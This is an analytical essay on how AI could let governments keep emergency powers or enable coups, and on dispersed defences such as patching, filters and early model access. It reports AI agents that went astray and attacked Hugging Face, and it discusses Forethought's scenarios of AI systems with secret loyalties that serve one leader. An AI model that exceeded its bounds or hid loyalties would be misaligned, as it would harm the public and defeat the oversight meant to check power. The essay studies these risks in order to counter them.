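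AI could remove this check gradually, even if each step were taken only to save money or respond faster to real attacks. An agency might first automate its clerical work and lose the people who would have noticed journalists' names on a list of suspects. It might then automate the work of the analysts who decide which suspects deserve attention. If robots and drones later became good enough to make arrests, they could carry out a ruler's orders with no one in between who might object.

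Human supporters also age, quarrel and change their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could avoid this by keeping a copy of a perfectly loyal model and repeatedly replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), an essay on AI and the limits of law, argues that AI agents might break a regime's laws or undermine it, because they have none of the psychology that makes people fear punishment or support a cause. The agents that attacked Hugging Face give this some support, since even a leading developer failed to keep them within bounds. But an agent that goes astray while pursuing a goal is a poor substitute for a soldier with a conscience, because it may hurt citizens as easily as protect them. A ruler may also need the agents' obedience only for the few days when people could still stop him.

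### AI-enabled coups

The fullest account of how a leader might exploit this is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and it identifies three risk factors:

- Singular loyalty. AI systems that openly obey one leader replace staff whose allegiance the leader would have had to earn and keep.
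- Secret loyalty. AI systems appear to serve an institution while furthering someone else's interests, as a human spy would.
- Exclusive access. A few people have much stronger AI than everyone else, and may be able to hide how strong it is.

A head of state is well placed to obtain singular loyalty because he already has a legitimate claim to obedience. In one of the scenarios, an army facing a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. Everyone is in a hurry, and the designers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders without settling which comes first. In some circumstances, the robots would therefore carry out an illegal order. Careful designers could make the same mistake. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is, and the robots would in effect have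 to take a side.

Emergencies make such shortcuts more likely. Davidson and his co-authors expect that a war, pandemic or natural disaster could lead a head of state to deploy AI quickly under emergency powers, with little oversight from the legislature or the public. A large AI-enabled attack would create the same pressure.

A president might even stage the attack himself. In one scenario, he brings all frontier AI development under a new agency and keeps the best systems for his own use. They help him win elections, watch the population and prosecute opponents selectively. He then uses the systems to attack critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Officials unsure who had attacked would struggle to expose the deception before the powers took effect. A president with exclusive access to hacking tools might also break into his own army's robots, disable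 some and use the rest to impose martial law.

Secret loyalties in AI systems could make defensive power permanent, because a state could repeal an emergency power, dismiss the officials who had used it, and still not know whom its AI systems served. According to Forethought, the head of an AI company would be more tempted to install such loyalties than a president, because the company builds the systems. In 2025, such deception was basic and easy to discover, and installing it took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Automated AI research could remove those colleagues, and auditors' tools could fall behind.

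Much of this is a forecast. The historical record supports the claims in *AI-Enabled Coups* about ordinary coups: more than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, a few battalions have sometimes been enough, and mature democracies rarely face even an attempt. But Forethought acknowledges that all three risk factors depend on AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, and the two kinds of loyalty also depend on governments and armies using such AI. Forethought predicts that military competition will make them do so, and that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as a human brain. AISI's tests of the Astra models show that AI has become much better at hacking since April 2025, but robots that could replace a regiment are still hypothetical.

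The argument relies on scenarios, so it is more informative about which checks would disappear than about how likely a coup is. Forethought itself thinks countermeasures could make the risk very low.

Rivalry between agencies offers some protection. Armies, police forces and intelligence services watch one another, and a president who wanted to seize power would have to win over or defeat several of them. That might remain true if each had its own AI, but it would be less true if they all bought from one supplier, because a single flaw or hidden loyalty could then affect every agency at once. Rivalry also does more to prevent a coup than to keep defensive powers from becoming permanent, because agencies that would never let one another take over the state may all want to keep the same database.

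### Watching opponents and keeping the best AI scarce

People who want to remove a government have to find one another, agree on a plan and act together, and surveillance can stop them before they start. Sania and colleagues describe Moscow residents who had joined earlier protests and who report that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had taken place.

AI makes selective enforcement easier even where governments acquire no new powers. Forethought observes that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. With enough AI labour, officials could search an opponent's tax returns, building permits and parking records for every minor offence, while leaving their own supporters alone. A sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless somebody renews it, would not help, because the powers would be old and permanent.

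Surveillance might also protect a democracy from a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention coup plotters among the groups that better surveillance could identify and stop. This seems right if the plotters are colonels, but it is less reassuring if the plotter is the president, because the people doing the monitoring report to the president.

Secrecy about the best AI can have a similar effect. Suppose a company finds that its new model can design weapons. The government restricts the model to a few users, which sensibly limits how many people could use it to mount an attack. Senior officials then ask for unrestricted access on grounds of national security, and nobody in the company is well placed to refuse. Outsiders now have weaker AI than the people they are supposed to check, and may not know how much weaker. If AI speeds up its own development, a delay of a few months before others get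 the same model could create an enormous gap in capability.

Giving everyone the same model would close the gap but make attacks easier. As a compromise, Forethought proposes sharing the model with several independent bodies, such as auditors and legislators from different parties.

The state's dependence on private suppliers may limit what it can do alone. According to Stead and Hobbs, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. A company that runs a government's AI on its own machines could refuse to serve an illegal purpose, and a government cannot change a contract's terms by itself. Stead and Hobbs call Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War a warning shot for the risks of concentrated power, but the dispute also shows that at least one supplier was independent enough to disagree with the department.

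A company that supplies an AI model to the state is a weak check on state power if the two want the same things. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) finds that corporate and military interests are moving closer together as defence partnerships expand. The check disappears if the state obtains the model's parameters and enough chips to run it, because the state then no longer needs the company's consent.

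### Citizens whose work the state no longer needs

Apart from elections, governments have a selfish reason to look after their people. Healthy and educated citizens do more work, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Hadshar, describes a scenario in which AI companies provide most of the US federal government's tax revenue in 2032. A general strike there would do the state relatively little harm.

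Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil or minerals tend to become less accountable. The comparison supports a moderate version of the worry. Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil, and it remains one, so a government can have revenue that doesn't come from taxing its citizens' wages and still answer to them. But oil never replaced soldiers and police, so a state that could do without its citizens' labour, taxes and military service all at once would be new.

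Defensive power could become permanent without anyone cancelling elections. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. Voters in that future choose whichever candidate offers them the nicest material benefits, and they accept the arrangement because they are getting rich. Such a state might keep an emergency surveillance system indefinitely because too few voters cared enough to end it.

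AI could also strengthen citizens. 80,000 Hours accepts that competition might give ordinary people ever better models, and that AI could make governments more transparent and could make direct democracy more practical by collecting people's preferences. A small opposition party with a good model could read every line of a budget, which today takes the staff of a ministry. Dissidents could share information more easily.

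Whether this would be enough depends partly on how far the public's AI lags behind the state's, but more on whether citizens keep some means of imposing their will. An excellent legal adviser, for example, is of little use if the government ignores court rulings.

### What remains after the law expires

A legislature can repeal a power while the state keeps the data, models, equipment and trained staff needed to use it. A power is legally reversible if the law can end the authority to use it. It is practically reversible if that capability is gone or out of reach once the authority has ended. Four cases show how much legal and practical reversibility can differ. The scenario in each is that a legislature granted the power for six months after a serious attack, and the six months are over.

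A database of phone records, journeys and faces can outlast the authority to search it. After that authority lapses, the records may remain on the agency's servers, in its backups, in copies that other agencies took, and in reports that quote them. An order to delete reaches only the copies that somebody has listed, and nobody can prove that there are no others. Some of the data loses its value within a few years, as people move house and change their numbers, but faces, fingerprints and DNA remain useful for much longer.

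The closest evidence comes from Sania and colleagues, who compared six AI systems in six countries. Officials formally dismantled only one, Amsterdam's welfare fraud detection system SlimmeCheck, after a series of audits found bias. Israel's military targeting system Lavender is allegedly no longer in use, though nobody has confirmed this, and the other four are expanding. The six are not a random sample, and the comparison doesn't test what happens when a law expires, but it suggests that officials seldom give up such systems voluntarily.

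The agency can delete every record in the database and still keep a model trained on them. The model is a large set of numbers that may fit on a portable drive. It may not be able to list who met whom in a given month, but it can still pick out people who behave as earlier suspects did. The surest remedy is to destroy the model and train another without the records, but the agency will resist this if the model also does useful work. A law that orders the deletion of "data" and doesn't mention models could let the agency keep using the model. Cutting off new data would still have some effect, because the model would become less accurate as people's habits changed.

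A remote shut-off built into chips is harder to remove but easier to disable. In a simple design, the chip stops working when it receives a command signed with a secret digital key. When the law requiring the shut-off expires, the mechanism remains in every chip sold under that law, including those that run hospitals, newspapers and courts. Destroying the key would make the mechanism harmless if nobody had kept a copy and the manufacturer could not install a new key through an update. Otherwise the danger lasts until owners replace the chips, which may take years. Until then, anyone who stole the key could carry out a very large attack by shutting the chips down.

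Police drones are the hardest of the four cases to reverse. When a government disbands a human police unit, the officers hand in their weapons and go home, and some might have refused to serve illegally anyway, but drones stay in their hangars, ready to fly. A legislature could ground them if it controlled their electricity, spare parts, communications and maintenance staff. A court could also order them grounded, but by then the drones may be stronger than any police force sent to enforce the order. With the database, the model and the chips, the courts and the police can at least compel an agency to comply. Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have an off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI's own judgment, though this would help only if somebody other than the ruler held it.

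Dependence makes all of these harder to reverse. Stead and Hobbs list it as a cause of entrenchment because alternatives to an AI system can disappear while people rely on it. A city that replaced most of its police officers with drones would need years to recruit and train new ones. Its council might vote to keep the drones for that reason alone, even if no one was plotting to entrench power.

### How long such a regime could last

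A regime that kept its whole population in complete subjection for centuries or millennia would be an example of what is called stable totalitarianism. No such regime has ever existed. The Nazis ruled for 12 years, though they had promised a thousand. The Soviet regime lasted 74 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. Communist governments fell across eastern Europe in 1989, ten years after Jeane Kirkpatrick, later the US ambassador to the United Nations, wrote that there were no historical grounds for expecting radical totalitarian regimes to transform themselves.

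This record is a reason for caution about predicting permanent tyranny, but it is weaker evidence about regimes that use AI, because AI might remove the causes that brought the earlier regimes down. On the night the Berlin Wall opened, for example, the officer in charge of one crossing raised the barrier for a growing crowd without orders to let it through, which an automated border post might not have done.

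The economist Bryan Caplan is the best-known proponent of this worry, mainly through "The totalitarian threat", a 2008 essay cited in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. In a 2005 post for Econlib, he argues that succession is the key to a regime's survival. A totalitarian state needs successors who still believe in it, but as long as freer countries exist, it must expose them to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously far behind its rivals. He concludes that the great dangers are technology that helps solve the succession problem and movement towards world government, which would remove the outside influences.

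*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists similar sources of past instability, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and changes in society that favour new values. AI could conceivably counter all of these. A state far enough ahead in AI could deter or defeat its rivals and watch for any sign of resistance at home. A dictator might leave an AI in charge of the army and the police, with instructions to pursue his goals after his death and error correction to stop those goals from drifting.

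Few people think this is likely. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%. It estimates that a dictator who tried to establish it once it was technically possible would have only a 5% chance of success, because he would have to solve hard technical problems while most of the world resisted him. It also quotes Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, Caplan's 5% is about 0.5% per century, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Both are guesses, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges about its own.

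A regime can ruin the lives of everyone under it without lasting a thousand years, and calculating how likely it is to survive is more useful over shorter periods. If the chance *r* that somebody reverses the regime is the same every year, the share of such regimes that survive *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ.

| Yearly chance of reversal | Still in place after 20 years | Still in place after 100 years |
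|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |

If regimes have a 10% chance of falling each year, about 12% survive for 20 years, compared with about 82% if the yearly chance is 1%. AI that lowers this chance could therefore make a regime last for most of an adult's life without making it invulnerable.

How long a regime lasts depends partly on how many causes of reversal remain. If a 10% yearly chance of reversal came in equal parts from mutiny, revolt, foreign pressure and the leader's death, and AI eliminated mutiny and revolt, the chance would fall to 5%, and 36% of regimes would last 20 years. If AI also removed foreign pressure, leaving only the leader's death, the chance would be 2.5%. About 60% would then last 20 years, but only 8% would last a century. Caplan's emphasis on succession therefore makes sense, since a single remaining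 weakness would eventually bring down most regimes.

The average reversal rate of past regimes could be badly misleading if new regimes differ widely in their chance of reversal. Suppose half have a 20% chance each year and the other half have none, because they have automated their armies. The average in the first year is still 10%. If every regime had a 10% chance each year, about 12% would survive for 20 years. In the mixed group, about half survive, and nearly all the survivors are automated. A reassuring record over the first few years would therefore be weak evidence of how many regimes would never fall.

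The risk also builds up across emergencies, even if each one is unlikely to do permanent damage. If, for illustration, each emergency carried a 5% chance of an irreversible change, the chance of at least one in twenty emergencies would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This calculation assumes that emergencies do not affect one another, which is doubtful. A country might learn from its early emergencies to write better limits, as some have, or each emergency might leave behind a database or a trained unit that makes the next government slightly more tempted to misuse its power.

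Halving the chance of irreversible change in each emergency, to 2.5%, would lower the overall chance to about 40%. Halving the number of emergencies from twenty to ten would have about the same effect, and better defences might achieve this without giving officials any new power over citizens.

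## Defences that leave power dispersed

In a dispersed defence, many owners protect their own systems instead of relying on one central authority. Owners who repair their software or filter the air in their buildings lower *s*, the chance that an attempt succeeds if nobody prevents it, and they can do this without knowing who is planning an attack. If this worked well enough, a government could keep people safe with few new powers over them.

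### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the best-known case for dispersed defence in a 2023 essay and extended it in *d/acc* (2025). The name is short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin opposes slowing all technology, arguing that delay is very harmful and that whoever cheats would get ahead. He wants people to build technologies that help defenders more than attackers and don't put a small elite in charge of everyone's safety.

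His examples cover four kinds of defence:

- Biological: air filters, cheap tests for viruses, and vaccines that hospitals could make from published instructions.
- Cyber: sandboxes, secure chips, and formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that software meets its specification.
- Physical: solar panels and batteries, which can keep a building running when the grid fails.
- Information: prediction markets, and Community Notes, a system in which users of a social network add corrections to one another's posts.

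Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. A day after scientists identify the virus, a software update lets pocket air testers recognise it. Most people do nothing at first and rely on the filtered air in their buildings. About 60% then wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Two months later the disease has gone, and no official has ordered anyone to do anything.

The story is fiction, but its arithmetic is sound. An outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose that number starts at 3, clean air halves it to 1.5, and masks and staying at home cut it by a further 40%, to 0.9. A hundred cases then lead to 90 more, then 81, and the outbreak ends after about 1,000 infections. This works even if nobody is perfectly protected and many people ignore the advice. But if each case infects 15 people, as can happen with measles,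 the same measures reduce the number only to 4.5, and the outbreak keeps growing.

Buterin also thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, and gives Switzerland as an example. Where attack is easy, he expects either a catastrophe or somebody who poses as a protector and stays in power permanently. He distrusts central authorities as defenders, partly because the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spread through the air.

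Easy defence does not always favour freedom, because who owns the defences matters as much as how strong they are. Castles were excellent defences, and they helped lords rule peasants, as Buterin recognises when he rejects feudalism as a model. An autocrat could likewise use verified software to protect his police network from hackers.

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to build all these defences, so governments must also slow down the dangerous technologies. His preferred response is legal liability, mainly for the users of an AI system but also for the companies that supply or develop it, because some users could never pay. He would consider extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks in causing a catastrophe, which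 would give everyone with a server a reason to secure it. A hospital whose equipment was hijacked could then be sued, so such a rule would need to spare owners who had taken reasonable care.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would accept a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Consumer devices would be exempt, but industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one unconnected to any military. The same signatures would authorise every chip, so the bodies could not switch off one country's chips and leave another's running.

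The pause would be a very large emergency power. Its all-or-nothing design is a good safeguard against favouritism. But if the chips need all three signatures to run, any one body could start a pause by withholding its signature, and ending it would take all three. A sunset clause would instead end the pause by default. A pause would also switch off most of the AI that defenders were using. Buterin calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps, because he expects that in five years a laptop will do what takes a supercomputer today.

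### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give a more systematic account of what a society can do once a dangerous capability has spread. They expect controls on developers to become less feasible as training costs fall. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

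By adaptation they mean reducing the expected harm from an AI capability while taking as given that it exists and how widely it has spread. They describe a chain in which somebody develops a capability, others get access to it, someone uses it dangerously, that use does some initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Society can still intervene at the last three steps. For a terrorist attack on a power grid, the measures might be:

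- Avoid. Make the attack harder to attempt or more costly to the attacker, for example by spotting intruders early and by agreeing with other countries to prosecute them.
- Defend. Make an attempt less likely to do harm, for example by using AI to find and repair flaws.
- Remedy. Limit the damage once the power has failed, with backup generators in hospitals, rehearsed plans for restarting the grid, and compensation.

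Defence and remedy mostly interfere little with people, but avoidance interferes more, because catching and punishing intruders takes police, prosecutors and some monitoring. A government that adopted the whole framework would therefore still need coercive powers.

Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and make no claim about how well each would work. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion essay, gives road safety as evidence that adaptation can succeed. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. The example is much less encouraging about how quickly adaptation happens, because cars had been common for decades before deaths began to fall, and several of the remedies needed laws and traffic police. Bernardi and colleagues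 worry that AI will create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some of the damage could be irreversible.

### What owners can do

AI helps defenders most directly in securing software. A model can read a program, look for an input that triggers a flaw, test that input and draft a repair. Someone who knows the program then has to check that the repair is correct and breaks nothing else.

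Developers can also prevent whole classes of flaws. A program written in the older language C may write data past the end of the memory set aside for it, and attackers can exploit this to run their own commands. Memory-safe languages such as Rust rule out most such errors. Rewriting old software in these languages has cost too much for most owners, but AI that writes code could make it affordable. The new version may contain new mistakes, so the owner still has to test it.

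A fallback that works offline protects against flaws that nobody has found. In 2021, criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The attack affected the company's accounting and billing, yet it disrupted the fuel supply. Small Wars Journal suggests that a key lapse may have been the lack of a proper plan for manual shutdown and restart. It recommends the US Army's practice of having primary, alternate, contingency and emergency systems. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing, all four would fail together once in 10,000 times. But if they shared an electricity supply, one power cut could disable them all.

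Filters and masks do a similar job against disease, and they work even if nobody has identified the pathogen. Stocks of good masks for nurses and power station staff could keep essential services running through an outbreak. Filters also reduce ordinary illness, so their owners benefit even if no attack comes. Jackson makes a similar point about resilience in general, arguing that a firm or country that adopts AI late but suffers less disruption could overtake one that adopted it first.

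Civil defence extends this preparation to households. The United States has usually sent help from regions that a disaster spared, but an AI-enabled attack might strike many regions at once. An article in Small Wars Journal therefore recommends local stockpiles, volunteers trained in first aid, and hospitals that can treat mass casualties with impaired computers. It names Sweden and Taiwan as countries whose programmes have kept up with modern threats. Sweden advises households to be able to manage for a week without help, and Finland requires the owners of large buildings to include shelters. These arrangements disperse protection, but they still involve compulsion. Swedish law can also oblige residents aged 16 to 70 to serve when the government raises the state of alert.

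### Early access for defenders

A developer can help defenders by letting them use a new model before anyone else. Anthropic tried this on 7 April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. A company draft that leaked beforehand warned of models that would exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders", according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely, and wanted defenders to use the time before then.

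The 11 outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation and only one bank, JPMorganChase. None was a hospital or a utility, although both run software that the partners make. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners were to share what they learned with the wider industry.

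Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June. After several weeks of work with these partners, software maintainers and the US government, Anthropic then extended the project to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet conditions Anthropic set.

Repairs came much more slowly. Openwall (2026), a computer-security site, quotes Anthropic's own count for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 repairs, or about 6%. The security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also objects that Anthropic withholds the details and expects people to trust it.

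The low repair rate is not as bad as it looks, because repairs were counted only 45 days after the launch, and developers conventionally have 90 days to respond before the finder publishes a flaw. Schneier's complaint about secrecy is stronger. Anthropic has good reason not to publish details of unrepaired flaws, since they would help attackers, but independent auditors could check a sample in confidence.

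The reported flaws were also a small part of the total. skybrian's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a blog post that quotes Anthropic's update, gives the model's estimate of 23,019 flaws in open-source code, 6,202 of them serious. Some of these may be false alarms. Anthropic blamed the delay on a shortage of people who can check reports and write and distribute fixes, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Much more money was available for finding flaws than for these maintainers. Alongside the $100 million in credits, Anthropic promised $4 million to open-source security organisations, or about $14,000 for each of the 281 projects if split equally.

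Buterin has long worried about this kind of shortage. Widely used software that nobody owns earns little, and he finds that voting schemes for distributing donations favour well-known projects over obscure components that many others depend on. A government could cheaply strengthen dispersed defence by paying the maintainers of such software, and doing so would give officials hardly any new power.

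OpenAI has a comparable programme called Daybreak. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI plans to use Daybreak to widen access and relax those restrictions.

### Whether repairs arrive in time

Early access helps only if owners install the repairs before attackers get a comparable model. The NCSC's Peter Haigh estimates that open-weight models in general are four to six months behind the frontier, but the gap for hacking could be shorter or longer. By early September 2026, less than five months after Glasswing began, an essay in Small Wars Journal had described two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, as having abilities like those of Mythos. That description is not a test result, but it is consistent with Haigh's estimate.

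Repairs can easily take that long. Anthropic explains that if developers release a repair within the 90 days, the finder usually waits about another 45 days before publishing the flaw, so that users have time to update. Many users need longer. The WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts in May 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released a repair for the flaw the attack exploited.

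The table below shows whether a hospital would be safe before attackers had a comparable model, either 120 or 180 days after early access began. The times are illustrative, and 60 days for installation is generous by the standard of 2017.

| Flaw found | Time to write repair | Time to install it | Hospital safe on | Safe by day 120? | Safe by day 180? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 90 days | 60 days | Day 150 | No | Yes |
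| Day 60 | 90 days | 60 days | Day 210 | No | No |
| Day 0 | 30 days | 60 days | Day 90 | Yes | Yes |
| Day 60 | 30 days | 60 days | Day 150 | No | Yes |
| Day 60 | 30 days | 14 days | Day 104 | Yes | Yes |

A head start of four to six months therefore gives owners who update quickly enough time, but many others need longer. Finding flaws faster would help less than writing and installing repairs faster, since those two steps take most of the time. A hospital may have to wait for a scanner's maker to approve the new software, and a power company cannot restart its control system whenever it likes.

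Releasing a fix also creates a danger, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and then attack anyone who hasn't updated. AI makes this comparison quicker, and a much weaker model may be enough for it than was needed to find the flaw. Whenever a new frontier model finds flaws that earlier models missed, users must again race to update before attackers reach them.

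Developers could lengthen the head start by releasing models in stages, as Bernardi and colleagues recommend. Governments can also help decide which repairs are most urgent. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the US Treasury to lead a clearinghouse for this purpose, according to Small Wars Journal.

### Weak links and attacks that outrun defence

Dispersed defence depends on thousands of owners, and some will do their part badly. Suppose each of 500 hospitals has a 99% chance of having installed a repair. The chance that at least one has not is over 99%, so an attacker who needs only one unrepaired hospital will almost certainly find one.

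But if the hospitals run separate systems, the attacker gets into about five of them, and the other 495 can take the patients from those five. Central control might raise the installation rate, but if it also put every hospital on one network, a single failure could close them all. Dispersed defence is weakest where owners only appear to be independent, as when all 500 hospitals use the same supplier for patient records and so share any flaws in its software.

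Some attacks may also move too fast for any defence that owners could install. A very contagious pathogen could infect millions of people before factories had made a vaccine, and air filters would not protect people in crowded homes without them. Buterin's optimism rests partly on past successes such as the recovery of the ozone layer, where people had years to notice the damage and correct it. Critics reply that a superintelligent AI, or a sufficiently deadly virus, might leave no chance to try again. They are right that waiting for harm and then adapting would fail in such a case. Defences built beforehand could still slow an attack, and even a few weeks' delay might help in producing a vaccine. But for a threat of this kind, dispersed defence can only supplement controls on the dangerous materials or the most capable models.

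Every problem so far is harder for poor countries. They can copy a software repair for almost nothing, but they can't copy trained engineers, ventilated hospitals or a reserve of transformers. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring how well a society could withstand AI-related shocks. It treats government policy as part of the answer, because policy affects how much resilience a country gets from its resources. A company that judged a model safe to release because rich countries could cope with it would leave others exposed. Rich countries would not be safe either, so they have a selfish reason to pay for defences abroad. A pathogen released in a badly defended city can reach the rest of the world by air, and attackers can launch attacks from hijacked computers anywhere.

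### Who chooses the defenders

Selective access to a model also creates a central authority. Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos to search their systems for vulnerabilities, and those it turned away had to wait for others to make repairs. A company in this position could favour its customers or withhold the model from a rival. A government that helped choose the organisations could reward allies and exclude a newspaper, an opposition party or another country's hospitals. Neither would need a new law to do this, and those excluded might never learn why.

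Anthropic also accumulates a list of flaws that nobody has repaired. The list would be very useful to a thief, or to an intelligence agency that preferred to exploit the flaws. A programme meant to disperse defence could therefore concentrate the means of attack, at least until the flaws were repaired.

Several changes would reduce this danger. Anthropic could publish its criteria for admission and let an outside body hear appeals. It could report each flaw promptly to the software's maintainers and keep no more detail than it needs. Competition also helps, because a hospital that Anthropic rejects might get into Daybreak. The best protection is the repair itself, because once a maintainer publishes it, everyone who uses the software can install it without asking Anthropic or a minister. Opening the model to everyone at once would end the gatekeeping, but defenders would lose their head start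 over attackers.

### The powers that remain

Dispersed defence relies most on advice and funding, the mildest powers a state has. Governments could pay software maintainers, subsidise filters and help small hospitals replace old machines. It is harder to do without mandatory security standards, because owners who neglect their software don't bear all the harm when attackers use it to reach others. Compelled reporting has a similar justification, since a water company that hides an intrusion deprives every other water company of a warning.

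Control over who may use a model is also necessary while defenders need a head start, even if a company exercises it instead of the state. It should end for each model once open-weight models of similar ability are available, because by then it mostly hinders defenders.

Dispersed defence would reduce the need for shutdown orders but not eliminate it. Hugging Face ended the July attack by cutting off the agents' access to its systems, without waiting for a government. A victim that could not do this, or did not know it was under attack, would depend on someone else to stop the agents. If the agents' developer refused or was too slow, only the state could compel it to stop them.

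Dispersed defence does not require general surveillance or an automated police force. But owners must detect attacks early enough to respond, and some detection methods come much closer to surveillance than others.

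## Detecting attacks without general surveillance

A state that screens its whole population for people planning attacks will mostly flag innocent people, because planners are rare. Suppose 100 people in a country of 100 million are planning an attack, and a test catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. Any real test of intentions would probably be far less accurate. Even so, this test would flag about 100,000 innocent people along with 99 planners. If investigators spent ten hours on each flag, they would need a million hours, or a year's work by about 600 people.

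### Mass screening and targeted inquiry

Facial recognition software in Wales flagged 2,470 people as potential criminals, and 2,297 of those flags were wrong, according to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*. That software could compare faces with photographs, but a system for detecting attack planning would have no equally clear reference, because so few people have planned attacks.

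In *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, contrasts identifying terrorists with detecting credit card fraud. Banks have many confirmed frauds to learn from, and they can clear up a mistake by contacting the customer. The council concluded that automated identification of terrorists was neither feasible nor desirable. AI has improved greatly since 2008, but it still has few real plots to learn from.

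Collecting more data may not make attackers easier to find. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that checks 1,000 facts about each person, such as places visited and payments made, and flags anyone with at least 15 suspicious matches. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching on each fact, or five matches on average, and about 226 in every million innocent people would be flagged. If the system checked 2,000 facts and kept the same threshold, the average would rise to ten matches and the false alarms to about 83,000 per million. Officials could raise the threshold, but they would then miss more people who are planning attacks. Pollanen doesn't model how many matches those people would produce, so the result doesn't prove that extra data always makes screening worse, but it does show that a long list of suspicious matches is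 weaker evidence than it looks.

The same test works well on a small group that investigators already have reason to suspect. Suppose a seized phone leads them to 1,000 people, ten of whom are planners. The test flags all or nearly all of the ten and about one innocent person. Investigators therefore need a lead to target their inquiry, such as a tip, a theft of dangerous material or a detected intrusion, and the state has to get it without screening everyone.

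Checking 100,000 false alarms with a second test requires officials or their software to look closely at the lives of 100,000 people who have done nothing. Bostrom's proposal to have AI classify everyone's activity would create this problem every day. Some people may accept 100,000 false alarms to prevent an attack that could kill millions, especially if AI does the checking. A second test, equally good and fully independent, would leave about 98 planners and only 100 innocent people. But two tests that use the same records tend to make the same mistakes.

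### Watching hazards instead of people

A health agency can look for a dangerous virus in sewage without knowing who is infected. In metagenomic sequencing, technicians collect a sample at a treatment plant, extract whatever genetic material is there and read it in short fragments, which software compares with known organisms. This could reveal a virus that nobody was looking for, whereas PCR, the usual laboratory method, finds only targets chosen beforehand. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, an early-warning project, worries most about a "stealth" pathogen that infects many people before they fall ill, such as a faster-spreading virus that resembles HIV.

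The largest American effort is a network called CASPER. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 samples the network collected from 27 sites over two years. SecureBio (2026), which now runs the observatory, reports that the network has detected measles 21 times. The first detection came from a single case in an area of more than a million people, but nobody yet knows how many cases the network missed.

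SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* explains how to estimate what a network would miss. Researchers measure what share of reads comes from a virus when 1% of people are infected, then calculate how many reads they need to find it earlier. If the share is one in ten million, a sample of a billion reads would contain about 100 from the virus. If only one person in 10,000 were infected, the same sample would contain about one, too few for a reliable alarm. Detecting an outbreak earlier therefore requires more sequencing.

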